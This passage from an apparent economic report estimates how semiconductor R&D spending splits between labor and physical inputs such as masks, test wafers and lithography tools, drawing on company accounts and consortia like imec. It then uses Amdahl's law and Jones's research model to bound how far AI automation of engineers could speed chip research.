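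Physical costs will remain harder to find. The rule has no separate category for masks, test wafers, design software or rented computing. If a company expenses research supplies without first recording them as inventory, they will probably fall into the remainder, which the company only has to describe. The depreciation figure will cover tools assigned to research, but not production tools that researchers borrow. Intel will still not have to disclose how much it spends on process development.

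A new international standard, IFRS 18, will similarly require companies that list expenses by function, such as research or marketing, to disclose how much employee pay, depreciation and amortization each line includes. It generally takes effect in January 2027, and in Taiwan in January 2028, according to the notes to TSMC's consolidated accounts, though Taiwanese companies may adopt it earlier.

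Other Taiwanese chip companies, such as the design company MediaTek, file parent-company accounts under the same regulations as TSMC, so those accounts should contain similar tables of research costs. A published split from MediaTek would be a better guide to chip design than an estimate for Nvidia, whose budget includes a lot of computing.

### Labor share by type of company

Labor accounts for a little over half of the combined research spending of TSMC, Nvidia and ASML. Nvidia affects this figure more than TSMC does because it spent more than twice as much on research. The labor share is lower than the US survey average of about two-thirds, partly because TSMC and ASML do most of their research in places with lower pay.

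The ranges in the table use the companies' reported costs, except TSMC's range, which allows for factory labor in research wafers (45%) and development costs within manufacturing (35%).

| Type of company | Example and year | Research expense | Labor share | Range | Status | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | TSMC parent company, 2025 | NT$237.0 billion | 41% | 35–45% | Disclosed; range inferred | How much development production lines absorb |
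| Designs and makes chips | Intel, 2024 | $16.5 billion | About 55% | 48–73% | Inferred | Division between design and process development |
| Design only | Nvidia, year to January 2026 | $18.5 billion | About 60% | 50–68% | Inferred | Size and growth of costs other than pay and computing |
| Equipment | ASML, 2025 | €4.7 billion | About 44% | 34–56% | Inferred | Proportion of staff doing research |

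## What research consortia and pilot lines spend

imec, a nonprofit research center in Belgium, spent 34% of its budget on staff in 2020, less than the 41% TSMC spent on research staff in 2025. Chipmakers, equipment makers and suppliers of materials share imec's cleanrooms in Leuven to work on manufacturing processes that are often years from production. imec doesn't make chips in volume, so its accounts largely avoid the problem of separating research costs from production costs.

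### imec's accounts

imec's income in 2020 was €653 million. About €508 million of it was turnover, mostly from research contracts, and much of the rest came from the Flemish government. The costs in this table are from its consolidated accounts for that year, the National Bank of Belgium's *Geconsolideerde jaarrekening*.

| imec, 2020 | € million | % of operating costs |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 211.2 | 33.7 |
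| Services and miscellaneous goods | 177.0 | 28.3 |
| Materials and goods for resale | 142.1 | 22.7 |
| Depreciation | 91.9 | 14.7 |
| Other | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | **626.2** | **100** |

The year before, the labor share was 33%. Materials and depreciation bring imec's physical share to about 37%, before counting any electricity or tool maintenance under services. Their individual shares are close to those of consumables and depreciation at TSMC, which are 25% and 15%.

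The services line is the main uncertainty, because some of it probably pays for researchers who aren't on imec's payroll. imec works with affiliated research groups, and its short-term debts at the end of 2020 included about €44 million listed as owed to them. It also leaves its Dutch sister foundation and several foreign offices out of its consolidated accounts, so any research it buys from them is probably recorded as a service. Labor made up 41% of costs if a quarter of the services line was researchers' pay, and 48% if half was.

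Goods for resale could also make the labor share look too low. imec orders chips from foundries for smaller companies, and whatever it spends on them isn't research spending.

Counting purchases of buildings and equipment instead of depreciation changes imec's 2020 labor share only slightly, to 35%. The book value of these assets fell by €15 million while imec recorded €92 million of depreciation, so it must have bought roughly €77 million of new ones. Purchases vary from year to year, though. An imec financial summary lists acquisitions, presumably of buildings and equipment, of €76.7 million in one year and €134.8 million in another. At the higher figure, the labor share for 2020 would have been 32%.

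imec has grown a lot since then. Companyweb's *Information about IMEC* gives the main Belgian entity 2,904 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from 2,244 in 2022, and a turnover of €804 million. It doesn't list personnel costs, but they can be estimated from two other figures. The entity's gross margin, roughly its income minus the goods and services it bought, was €586 million, and its profit was €94 million. The €492 million difference went mainly on staff and depreciation.

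Staff accounted for 69% of the equivalent amount at imec in 2020. If that proportion held, imec spent about €338 million on staff in 2025, or €116,000 per full-time equivalent. Its total costs depend on how much grant income it received on top of its turnover. If grants came to between €145 million (about the same as in 2020) and €250 million, labor made up 35–40% of total costs.

### NanoIC and CEA-Leti's pilot line

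In February 2026 imec opened NanoIC, a pilot line for processes beyond the 2-nanometer node. It will cost €2.5 billion, according to the European Commission's *EU invests €700 million in newly opened NanoIC* (2026). The EU is paying €700 million, national and regional governments another €700 million, and industry €1.1 billion. ASML is the largest private contributor, according to Techzine's *Imec opens NanoIC line for ultra-advanced chips*.

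Imec and its partners will install more than a hundred new tools for the NanoIC pilot line over five years. Imec is also building a 4,000-square-meter cleanroom, according to *imec opens NanoIC pilot line to drive innovation in sub-2 nm SoC*.

The EU's share comes through the Chips Joint Undertaking (Chips JU), which combines EU and national money for chip research. Chips JU's *Appendix 2* (2023) shows how it expected to divide its own contribution to each pilot line. The second pilot line in the table, hosted by the French public research institute CEA-Leti, develops FD-SOI, a type of transistor built over an insulating layer to save power. The third is for packaging, which combines several chips into one component.

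| Planned EU money, € million | Beyond 2 nm (imec) | FD-SOI (CEA-Leti) | Packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 200 (29%) | 200 (48%) | 200 (54%) |
| Set-up, integration and process development | 460 (66%) | 210 (50%) | 149 (40%) |
| Operation | 40 (6%) | 10 (2%) | 21 (6%) |
| **Total** | **700** | **420** | **370** |

Labor is only part of the set-up budget, because process development also requires wafers, chemicals and tool maintenance. In 2020, imec spent 40% of its costs excluding depreciation on staff. If the set-up and operating money is split the same way, about 28% of the EU's contribution to NanoIC and 21% of its contribution to CEA-Leti's pilot line will go to labor.

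The labor share of NanoIC's whole €2.5 billion budget could be even lower. It would be 16% if governments divided their money as the EU does and industry contributed only equipment.

CEA-Leti's pilot line, FAMES, has a budget of €830 million, half from the Chips JU and half from participating states. The overall split between engineers and wafers, masks and tools is hard to estimate without knowing how the states' half will be spent.

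These percentages cover several years of building up a facility and count the tools at full price. imec depreciates scientific equipment over three or five years. If equipment accounts for 29% to 60% of NanoIC's budget, five-year depreciation would be €143 million to €300 million a year once everything is running. Even the lower figure exceeds imec's total depreciation in 2020.

imec's accounts may not show all of this, because the Joint Undertaking will own half of the equipment acquired for the pilot line. If imec records only the half it owns, its published labor share will be higher than the labor share of the work done there.

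The small amounts for operation may not reflect the full cost of running the lines, because the EU pays at most half of eligible operating costs and users pay for access. Large companies pay market rates or cost plus a reasonable margin, while universities and small companies can pay less.

### SEMATECH, Albany and the US national center

American consortia have published their total budgets but little about how that money divides between people and physical costs. Fourteen American chipmakers founded SEMATECH in 1987 to improve chip manufacturing after Japanese companies had overtaken them. It had a budget of roughly $200 million a year, half from the Department of Defense, and a research fab in Austin, Texas.

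SEMATECH soon shifted much of its effort to helping equipment suppliers improve their machines. Money for a supplier's project counts as non-labor spending even if it pays the supplier's engineers, so a low labor share at SEMATECH would not have meant that the research needed few people.

Federal funding for SEMATECH ended in 1996, and the consortium later moved to Albany, New York. The Albany NanoTech Complex is now one of the main American sites for shared process development. In *Technology Clusters and National Power*, Kersten (2026) credits its success to sustained public investment, shared infrastructure and partnerships with industry. This mix of funders makes it hard to find a single budget that covers all the research there.

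In December 2023 New York State announced a $10 billion research center at Albany, with $1 billion from the state and the rest expected from companies. The total covers a new building, an advanced lithography machine and research that companies planned to do later. Calculating a yearly labor share would require knowing how much is for construction and how many years the rest will last.

Suppose a center spends $1 billion on a building and tools in its first year, and $200 million a year to run them, half of it on staff:

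| Period and costs counted | Labor | Total | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, all spending | $0.1 billion | $1.2 billion | 8% |
| Ten years, all spending | $1.0 billion | $3.0 billion | 33% |
| Any year, running costs only | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion | 50% |

The 33% figure is closest to what a company would report, because a company would depreciate the building and tools over ten years, which would add $100 million to each year's costs. A forecaster who used the first-year figure would conclude that automating the staff could hardly speed up the research.

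As with the Albany machine, a center can also pay for equipment long before its partners can use it. The machine is a High NA EUV model, which prints finer patterns than earlier extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Hess reported in *Albany NanoTech Complex acquires ASML High NA EUV tools for chip research* (2026) that parts had reached Albany by July 2026.

The center opened on November 30, 2026. *NY Creates unveils latest in chips manufacturing efforts* (Shrestha, 2026) describes it as the first publicly owned center of its kind in North America. *Albany chip research center opens after its first wafer runs* (2026) reports that the center had run its first wafers by then, but the machine still had to finish qualification before industry partners could use it. So engineers had been installing and testing the machine for at least four months before it was available for partners' experiments.

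The federal government had planned its own center at the same Albany complex. In the last years of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department set up the National Semiconductor Technology Center and chose a new nonprofit, Natcast, to run it. They planned to spend up to $825 million at first on an EUV Accelerator there. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) describes the accelerator as one of three research facilities meant to fill the gap between university labs and company production lines.

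In August 2025 the Commerce Department voided up to $7.4 billion of funding for Natcast. The department oversees $50 billion in semiconductor programs, including this funding, according to GAO (2026), the US government's audit office. Manufacturing Dive reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick accused the previous administration of creating Natcast illegally and gave responsibility for the center to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The three facilities will not go ahead as planned.

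The $7.4 billion and the $825 million were upper limits on what the government might spend, so neither should be counted as past research spending. The $825 million was also mainly for setting up a facility. The shared High NA center in Albany opened in 2026 after a federal plan for the same site fell through, so the two budgets shouldn't be added together either.

### Tools from suppliers

Suppliers often lend tools to a research center or sell them at a discount. They want chipmakers to try their machines early, and they learn from the results. A borrowed tool may add nothing to the center's recorded costs except upkeep, which makes the measured labor share too high.

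A discount has the same effect on a smaller scale. If a center buys a €50 million tool for €30 million and uses it for five years, it records €6 million of depreciation a year instead of €10 million, even though the research needs the same tool.

imec accounts for some of these arrangements in a way that probably reduces the error. Under what it calls "in kind" contracts, it buys tools, materials or software from a supplier and also agrees to provide research, training or access to its research programs. According to the accounts filed with the National Bank of Belgium, imec records the services it still owes as a liability and counts them as income when it delivers them.

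In effect, imec covers part of the tool's price with research. If it records the tool at its full value, the depreciation is correct and the labor share isn't distorted. A tool that a supplier lends would still be missing from the depreciation.

imec doesn't disclose the amount of these contracts separately. It had €162 million of accrued liabilities and deferred income at the end of 2020, a total that includes the services it owed along with other income received in advance.

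ASML's contribution to NanoIC raises the same problem. A supplier might give cash, discount a machine, lend it or send engineers to run it. Even if these contributions were worth the same amount, they could have quite different effects on the labor share that imec reports.

### Researchers on loan

Member companies also send their own researchers to work at shared research centers, often for a year or more. If the company keeps paying them, the center's accounts omit their cost and the measured labor share is too low. If the center repays the company, it may record the payment as a service, which also lowers the measured labor share.

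Staff on loan from member companies can make up a large part of a consortium's workforce. By the mid-1990s, they were more than half of SEMATECH's technical staff of about 400. At imec, the headcount depends on who is included. Its entry in SEMI's membership directory lists a team of "more than 6,000 employees and top researchers", about twice the number on the Belgian entity's payroll. That figure probably includes visiting researchers, people at universities and employees of other imec organizations.

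At the estimated €116,000 each, 6,000 people would cost about €700 million, or two-thirds of the group's €1.03 billion income in 2024. The filed accounts suggest a labor share of little more than a third.

The effects of borrowed tools and visiting researchers on the labor share could partly cancel out. If imec had borrowed tools in 2020 that would have added €50 million to its costs, counting them would lower its labor share from 34% to 31%. If it had also hosted 500 researchers who cost their employers €100,000 each, counting only the researchers would raise the share to 39%, and counting both would raise it to 36%. The tool and researcher figures are invented, but both corrections are plausible for a center of imec's size.

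Industry-wide totals still include the visitors' pay, because it appears in their employers' research budgets. Membership fees, however, can be counted twice, once when a company records its fee as a research cost and again when the center spends the money on engineers or wafers. Anyone adding company and consortium budgets together has to subtract the fees first.

### How well shared facilities represent process development

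imec is a better guide to process development than the average for US chip companies, which includes a great deal of chip design. Its labor share of 34% in 2020, and perhaps 35–40% in 2025, is close to TSMC's 41%. The two organizations differ in size and purpose, and they keep their accounts under different rules, so the agreement is fairly strong evidence that labor makes up well under half of process development costs at Belgian or Taiwanese pay.

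The labor share would be higher if the same work were done at US pay levels. But even if imec's staff had cost twice as much in 2020 and everything else had cost the same, the labor share would have been 50%, still well below the 64% in the 2022 US survey.

imec isn't a pure example of process development either. Its research extends to artificial intelligence, communications, health and farming, and much of that work probably uses fewer wafers than developing a new node. Leaving it out would lower the labor share. Including the researchers hidden in the services line would raise it, possibly by more.

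Shared facilities mostly test new materials, transistor shapes and individual process steps, often before a manufacturer has chosen what to use in its next node. Getting the full sequence of steps ready for production takes many more complete wafers, so labor's share of spending at that stage could be lower than imec's, even if the engineers earn the same.

The set-up budget for NanoIC, a pilot line that is still buying tools, suggests a labor share of 16–28%, but it counts equipment in full in the years of purchase. imec's own accounts are better evidence for early process research, and TSMC's are better for the later work of getting a process ready for production.

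## What masks, test wafers and tools cost

At US pay levels, labor makes up about 60% of the cost of designing a leading-edge chip and about 45% of the cost of a year of process development. These percentages come from two hypothetical budgets, which use real prices wherever companies, analysts or the press report them. An itemized budget can show which purchases matter most and how much the labor share changes when one of them changes, whereas company accounts give totals for whole departments.

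### Masks

*EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the price of a mask set for the most advanced nodes at about $40 million. This is an analysts' estimate, because foundries don't publish their prices.

Masks for older nodes are far cheaper. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*, Progler of the mask maker Photronics says mask sets for the 45-nanometer node cost over $1 million when the node was new and cost far less now. AnySilicon's *Semiconductor Wafer Mask Costs* attributes such declines to more mature production, demand and competition.

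The decline may not continue. Levinson, a lithography consultant, points out in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change* that many older nodes rely on tools that companies fully depreciated decades ago. Those tools are now wearing out, and a replacement can cost $20 million.

The price of a mask set depends first on how many masks it contains. When the lines in a layer are too close together to print in one pass, chipmakers split the pattern across two or more masks and print them in turn, a technique called multiple patterning. Fujimura of the mask software company D2S says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* that some chips needed more than 100 masks before EUV arrived at around the 7-nanometer node. EUV light has a much shorter wavelength than the light used before it, so one EUV pass could replace two or three of the older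 passes.

As lines have shrunk further, EUV layers have started to need multiple patterning too. SemiAnalysis' *EUV Requirements Halved* counts one EUV multiple-patterning step in TSMC's 5-nanometer process and several at 3 nanometers. It estimates that 2-nanometer processes could have more than ten, unless manufacturers adopt a pattern-shaping machine from Applied Materials.

The other main driver is the time each mask takes to make. A mask writer draws the pattern with beams of electrons. Mask makers surveyed by the eBeam Initiative (2020), an industry group, reported an average of 12.14 hours per mask on multi-beam machines. At that rate, a set of 80 masks would take one machine nearly six weeks. About 9% of EUV masks failed, so mask makers had to write roughly 11 to get 10 good ones.

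Writing the pattern is only part of making a mask. Semiconductor Digest's *eBeam Initiative surveys report increased optimism for EUV and new photomask trends* (2017) describes an earlier survey in which preparing the data for a mask took more than 21 hours at 7 to 10 nanometers, and the whole job took almost 12 days. Much of the remaining time probably goes on processing, inspection and repair.

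High-NA EUV will make masks slower to write and harder to inspect. A high-NA machine prints only half the usual area at once, so a large chip needs two masks for a layer, and the two images have to meet exactly. Fenger of the software company Synopsys says no existing review tool can load both masks and show the combined image at the join. If both masks have a defect there, it isn't clear how a mask maker would check the repair.

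A mask set costs the same however few wafers it prints, so masks cost far more per wafer in research than in production. If a successful product uses 100,000 wafers, a $40 million set adds $400 to the cost of each. On a test run of 100 wafers, the same set adds $400,000 per wafer, many times the cost of the wafer itself.

### Wafers

TSMC charges around $30,000 for a 2-nanometer wafer and $25,000–27,000 for a 3-nanometer one, according to TechNode's *TSMC sets 2nm wafer price at $30,000* (2025). Another press report from the same week, TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025), gives about $20,000 for 3 nanometers. A 10–20% increase on that would put 2-nanometer wafers at only $22,000–24,000. The price probably varies by customer.

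A design company pays this price for its test wafers, but a foundry running its own experiments pays only what the wafers cost to make, which excludes the profit.

Much of that cost is depreciation. Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* reports an estimate from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) for a factory that can start about 50,000 wafers a month. Depreciating the whole $28 billion over five years, as TSMC does with machinery, comes to $5.6 billion a year, or about $9,300 per wafer at 600,000 wafers a year. This is a little high because buildings last longer than five years, but it also assumes the factory is always full. A development line that uses its tools half as intensively would have depreciation of about $18,700 per wafer.

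Each extra patterning pass also adds materials and machine time. Applied Materials estimates that avoiding a second EUV pass on one layer saves about $50 per wafer, though SemiAnalysis disputes this. At that rate, ten extra passes would add $500, less than 2% of the price of a 2-nanometer wafer. Multiple patterning therefore seems to add more to a design company's mask costs than to its test wafer costs.

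### Lithography tools

ASML's sales figures are the best evidence on tool prices. The averages in this table are sales divided by the number of machines, using figures for the first half of the year from ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2026* (2026).

| Lithography machine | Number sold | Sales, € million | Average price, € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-NA EUV | 3 | 1,188.9 | 396 |
| Standard EUV | 29 | 6,708.5 | 231 |
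| Deep ultraviolet, immersion | 40 | 3,331.7 | 83 |
| Deep ultraviolet, dry (ArF) | 13 | 367.3 | 28 |
| Deep ultraviolet, dry (KrF) | 65 | 772.6 | 12 |
| I-line (oldest type) | 20 | 113.1 | 6 |

In dollars, a high-NA machine averaged about $450 million and a standard EUV machine about $265 million. Press reports usually put high-NA machines lower, at up to $400 million. ASML's sales figures are better evidence, but the high-NA average isn't very reliable because it covers only three machines. The one high-NA machine in ASML's sales for the first half of 2025 brought in only €274 million, and the company's *Annual Report 2025* lists just four high-NA sales for the whole year.

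Early EUV machines cost roughly €100–120 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* (2026). ASML has raised the price with each generation, largely because newer models process more wafers. The older models process 160–170 an hour, the NXE:3800E 220 and the NXE:3800F 260. The extra speed suits a busy factory, but a research line that needs the newer machine for its precision has to pay for speed it may hardly use.

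At the average price, five-year depreciation on a standard EUV machine is €46 million a year. If the machine exposes 220 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time, it makes about 1.35 million exposures a year, and depreciation comes to €34 per exposure. On a pilot line that makes only 100,000 exposures a year, it comes to €463 per exposure.

High-NA machines are still used mostly for development. They had made just over 1.35 million exposures in total by mid-July 2026, when ten were running at four customers, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML expects High-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end*. One busy standard machine could make that many in a year. DIGITIMES reports that Intel has run roughly 300,000 trial wafers through its first two high-NA machines. Most of these wafers probably went through the machine only once, because a finished wafer needs dozens of layers.

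One high-NA exposure costs 2.5 times as much as a standard one, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Intel has championed High-NA EUV chipmaking tools*. The article also describes IBM simulations in which a single high-NA exposure could still save money if it replaced three or four standard masks. To test this on its own chips, a company first has to buy or borrow a high-NA machine.

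### Design software and computing

Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that companies that only design chips spend $80,000–150,000 per engineer each year on software, licensed designs and verification, while companies that also make chips spend $40,000–80,000. Because vendors negotiate every contract privately, they reconstructed these figures from financial reports and interviews with customers.

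Design software for the 3-nanometer node costs three to five times as much as software for the 28-nanometer node. Design software makes up 9–12% of the semiconductor industry's research spending, or 12–15% including designs licensed from software vendors.

Emulators are a large extra cost. A company might install $50 million worth, depreciate them over five to seven years, and pay $3–5 million a year per system for software and maintenance. A flagship AI chip needs 6–12 months of continuous emulation.

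Software spending doesn't necessarily fall when a company needs fewer engineers. Vendors used to sell one license per engineer but increasingly sell a pool of usage credits that any engineer or program can draw on. AI design tools run hundreds of versions of a layout and can use three to five times as many credits per project.

### The $725 million chip

IBS has also produced the most widely quoted estimates of what a whole chip costs to design. It estimates that a fairly large 2-nanometer chip costs $725 million (Shilov, *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*). About $314 million of this, or 43%, is for software, such as the drivers and firmware that make the chip usable, and $154 million, or 21%, is for verification.

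The remaining $257 million has to cover everything else, which IBS's charts for earlier nodes list as architecture, the checking of licensed designs, layout, prototypes, and validation of the finished chip. Of these, only prototype spending goes mostly to masks and wafers.

IBS doesn't say how much of its total is engineers' pay, but other prices put a limit on it. Two mask sets would cost $80 million, and software and licensed designs, at 12–15% of the total, would cost $87–109 million. That leaves 74–77%, some of which pays for computers, packaging and test equipment. Engineers' pay is therefore probably no more than three-quarters of the total.

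The Semiconductor Industry Association estimates that the cost of designing a chip rose from about $30 million for 65 nanometers in 2006 to $542 million for 5 nanometers in 2020. One reason is that the complexity of chips is growing faster than the productivity of engineers. Wong and colleagues estimate that complexity grows roughly 50% a year and productivity about 20%, which implies that the effort needed to design a new chip grows 25% a year.

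The estimates don't always agree, though. VBsemi's *Cost Allocation in Semiconductor Chip Production* (2022) cites figures from the chip company Marvell of $43 million for 28 nanometers, $249 million for 7 and $449 million for 5. Marvell's 2-nanometer figure is $724 million, so its numbers probably came from IBS. If the association's numbers also came from IBS, then IBS must have changed its 5-nanometer estimate by nearly $100 million.

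Shilov mainly objects that IBS assumes a company with no existing designs, which has to develop a large chip from scratch. Hardly any company is in that position. Startups usually design something smaller and license whatever they can, and large companies can reuse their existing circuits and software. IBS also assumes traditional methods, without the AI design tools that companies now use.

These are good reasons to think that $725 million is too high for a typical chip, though it may not be for a whole family of products. Shilov notes that large companies often spend hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions, on a platform that several chips share.

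Reusing old designs saves engineers' time but doesn't make masks cheaper, so it lowers the labor share. Suppose engineers' time is 75% of IBS's total and masks are $80 million. If reuse halved every cost except masks, the total would fall to about $400 million and the labor share to 68%.

Whether drivers and firmware count as chip research affects the labor share more than the price of masks does. If a company has already written this software for an earlier chip, the cost falls by $314 million to $411 million. If all of that $314 million was pay, the labor share of the remaining cost is 56%.

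### A leading-edge chip with two tape-outs

The first invented budget is for a 2-nanometer chip that needs two tape-outs, each with a full mask set. In the middle case, an average of 400 engineers work on it for two and a half years, or 1,000 engineer-years.

Each engineer costs $350,000 a year, slightly more than the $334,000 US chip companies spent on labor per research employee in 2021. Software and licensed designs cost $115,000 per engineer, the middle of the published range. The figures for computing, the number of wafers, and packaging and testing costs are assumptions.

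| $ million | Assumption | 500 engineer-years | 1,000 engineer-years | 2,000 engineer-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $350,000 per engineer-year | 175 | 350 | 700 |
| Software and licensed designs | $115,000 per engineer-year | 58 | 115 | 230 |
| Computing and emulators | $20,000 per engineer-year | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Masks | 2 sets at $40 million | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Wafers | 200 at $30,000 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
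| Packages, test boards, testing | $7.5 million per tape-out | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| **Total** | | **344** | **586** | **1,071** |
| Labor share | | 51% | 60% | 65% |
| Physical share | | 29% | 17% | 9% |

Team size is the most uncertain input, because companies rarely disclose how many people work on one chip. Quadrupling the team raises the labor share by only 14 percentage points, since every engineer also needs software and computing. At these prices, the labor share can't go above 72%, however large the team is.

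Software prices matter about half as much. At $80,000 per engineer the labor share is 64%, and at $150,000 it is 56%.

The number of tape-outs could matter more. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a new version of a leading-edge chip costs $50–100 million and delays the product by 6–12 months. At the prices in the table, a fix that takes half the team six months costs a similar amount, $99 million. Pay accounts for only $35 million (35%) of this, while software and computing cost $13.5 million and masks, wafers and testing cost $50.5 million.

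Each extra version therefore lowers the labor share. Intel made 12 versions of its Sapphire Rapids processor before it was ready to sell in volume, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*. Ten more full versions of the example chip would lower its labor share to 44%. This is an extreme case, since seven of Intel's 12 versions were minor revisions. If the example chip's second tape-out were a minor revision that replaced a tenth of the masks, the labor share would be 64%.

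### A year of process development

The second budget is for a company that employs 2,000 people to develop a new process and runs 25,000 test wafers through the full sequence in a year. The factory in IBS's estimate starts about twice that many wafers in a month.

At that factory's cost per wafer, the line would need $1.2 billion of buildings and tools. The example doubles this to $2.3 billion because a development line needs at least one of every tool, and many are idle part of the time. Depreciation over five years is then about $18,700 per wafer.

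Pay is set at $350,000 per person, as in the chip project, so that the comparison doesn't depend on where people work. This figure is generous for a team that includes technicians. Software and computing cost $60,000 per person, the middle of the range for companies that make chips. Materials, energy and maintenance are assumed to cost $6,000 per wafer, and the team needs three mask sets for test chips.

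| $ million | Assumption | 10,000 wafers | 25,000 wafers | 50,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000 at $350,000 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Depreciation | About $18,700 per wafer | 187 | 467 | 933 |
| Materials, energy, maintenance | $6,000 per wafer | 60 | 150 | 300 |
| Masks | 3 sets at $40 million | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Software and computing | $60,000 per person | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| **Total** | | **1,187** | **1,557** | **2,173** |
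| Labor share | | 59% | 45% | 32% |
| Physical share | | 31% | 47% | 62% |

Companies don't publish how many test wafers they use, and the labor share depends heavily on that number. The table assumes that a line with fewer wafers also has fewer tools. If a company needs the same $2.3 billion line whether it runs 10,000 wafers or 50,000, the labor share varies much less, from 48% to 41%. The actual variation is probably between these two cases, because a company can add etching machines as it runs more wafers but needs a whole EUV machine even if it would use only half its capacity.

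The $30,000 selling price of a wafer already covers the cost of the factory's tools, so charging each test wafer at that price and then adding depreciation would count the tools twice. This would lower the labor share in the middle case from 45% to 32%.

Counting the tools in full in the year of purchase would lower the share further, to 20%. That is within the 16–28% range that the planned budget for imec's NanoIC pilot line suggests.

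TSMC's accounts offer another check. At its average labor cost of about $142,000 per employee, the labor share would be 25% with 25,000 wafers and 37% with 10,000. TSMC reports 41%, which is closest to the case with the fewest wafers. Either its researchers use fewer wafers per person than the middle case assumes, or some of the cost of their experiments is counted under manufacturing. If they do use fewer wafers, 45% is too low for process development at US pay levels, and the true share could be closer to 60%.

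### How far apart design and process development are

Labor makes up most of the spending on design, even at the leading edge, but probably not on process development. In the middle cases, labor's share is 15 percentage points higher for design, a little less than the gap of about 19 points between Nvidia and TSMC. The difference almost disappears if process engineers use only 10,000 wafers a year, and grows to 28 points if they use 50,000.

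The shares spent on physical inputs differ much more than the labor shares, at 17% for design and 47% for process development. For each year of one person's work, the chip project spends about $100,000 on masks, wafers and testing, while process development spends about $370,000 on physical inputs. The labor shares are closer because software and computing take 23% of the chip project's budget but only 8% of process development's.

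Both middle cases fall below the 64–66% average in the US survey, partly because both examples are at the leading edge, while many companies design chips for older nodes, where masks and software are much cheaper.

For a 45-nanometer chip that takes 100 engineer-years, labor would cost $35 million at the same pay, and software would cost $2.9 million at a quarter of the leading-edge price. Two mask sets would cost at most about $2 million, and another $2 million should cover computing, wafers and testing. Labor would then be 84% of the total, close to the roughly 80% that the survey suggested for chip design.

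## How much faster research could go if only labor were automated

If AI did all the work of chip researchers instantly and nothing else changed, chip research in the United States could go at most 2.9 times as fast. This figure comes from Amdahl's law and the 66% labor share in the 2021 US survey. It assumes that better engineering can only partly make up for a shortage of wafers and tools. With the same labor share but other assumptions, the maximum speedup can range from none to unlimited.

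### Amdahl's formula

Suppose a research project takes one year. People's work accounts for a fraction *L* of that time, and processing wafers and running tools take the rest, 1 − *L*. If AI makes the people's part *k* times as fast, that part shrinks to *L*/*k* of a year and the rest stays as it was. The project now takes (1 − *L*) + *L*/*k* years, so:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *L*) + *L*/*k*)

As the labor speed-up *k* grows, *L*/*k* approaches zero and the overall speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *L*), the Amdahl bound. In the 2021 survey, labor's share *L* is 0.657. Making labor ten times as fast would therefore speed up research by a factor of 1/(0.343 + 0.0657), or about 2.4, and unlimited acceleration of labor would speed it up by a factor of about 2.9.

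The table applies the formula to several labor shares. The last row uses 0.657.

| Labor share | Similar to | Labor 2 times as fast | Labor 10 times as fast | No limit on labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | imec (34%) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.50 | Intel, low estimate (48%) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.60 | A leading-edge chip design | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.66 | US survey, 2021 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

When labor is a small share of research spending, making AI even faster soon adds little. If that share is 30%, making labor ten times as fast already brings research to within 5% of its maximum speed.

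The survey average can also hide a slow step. The survey loosely suggests that companies that only design chips spend 81% of their research money on labor, while companies with factories spend 43%. If so, research could go at most 5.3 times faster in the first group and 1.8 times faster in the second. A chip that needs a new manufacturing process can't go into production until the process is ready, so a design team that finishes early may just wait longer.

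*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to work that people share with AI agents, where the part that doesn't speed up is human thinking about unfamiliar problems. It also mentions Gustafson's law (1988), which is about using extra processors to do more work in the same time instead of the same work in less time.

Chip engineers could also use AI to simulate more recipes before each experiment and to study each wafer more closely, so they learn more from the same number of wafers. Amdahl's formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes every project needs a fixed amount of wafer processing.

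### Jones's model of research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) divides research into many tasks. People can do all of them and machines can do some. Machines include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person would.

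The rate of progress is a kind of average of what the laboratory gets done on each task. The bottleneck parameter, theta, determines which kind:

- At theta = 1 it is the ordinary average, so doing very well on one task makes up for doing badly on another.
- At 0 it is the geometric mean.
- At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest values.
- As theta approaches minus infinity, only the worst task matters.

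Jones assumes that theta is below zero. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) gave an example using cancer research. If half the tasks became infinitely productive and the other half stayed at a productivity of 1, the harmonic mean would be only 2.

In the 2025 model, the laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress. Jones calculates the effect of better AI from theta and the current shares of the budget spent on people and machines. If theta is −1 and part of the work becomes infinitely productive, progress speeds up by a factor of one over the square of the share of the budget now spent on the rest.

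Amdahl's formula would give one over that share, without squaring it. Jones's answer is higher because the laboratory can move the money it no longer needs for the improved work to the rest.

Jones takes a labor share of about two-thirds from US and OECD figures for research in general, which leaves a third for machines and other inputs. In one example, these non-labor inputs become infinitely productive, so two-thirds of the cost remains and progress becomes 2.25 times as fast. In another, AI can do only half of the non-labor tasks, so five-sixths of the cost remains and progress becomes 1.44 times as fast.

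Neither example automates any labor, and human researchers are the main bottleneck in both. The 2.25 and 1.44 figures therefore can't be used as limits on what AI could achieve by replacing chip engineers.

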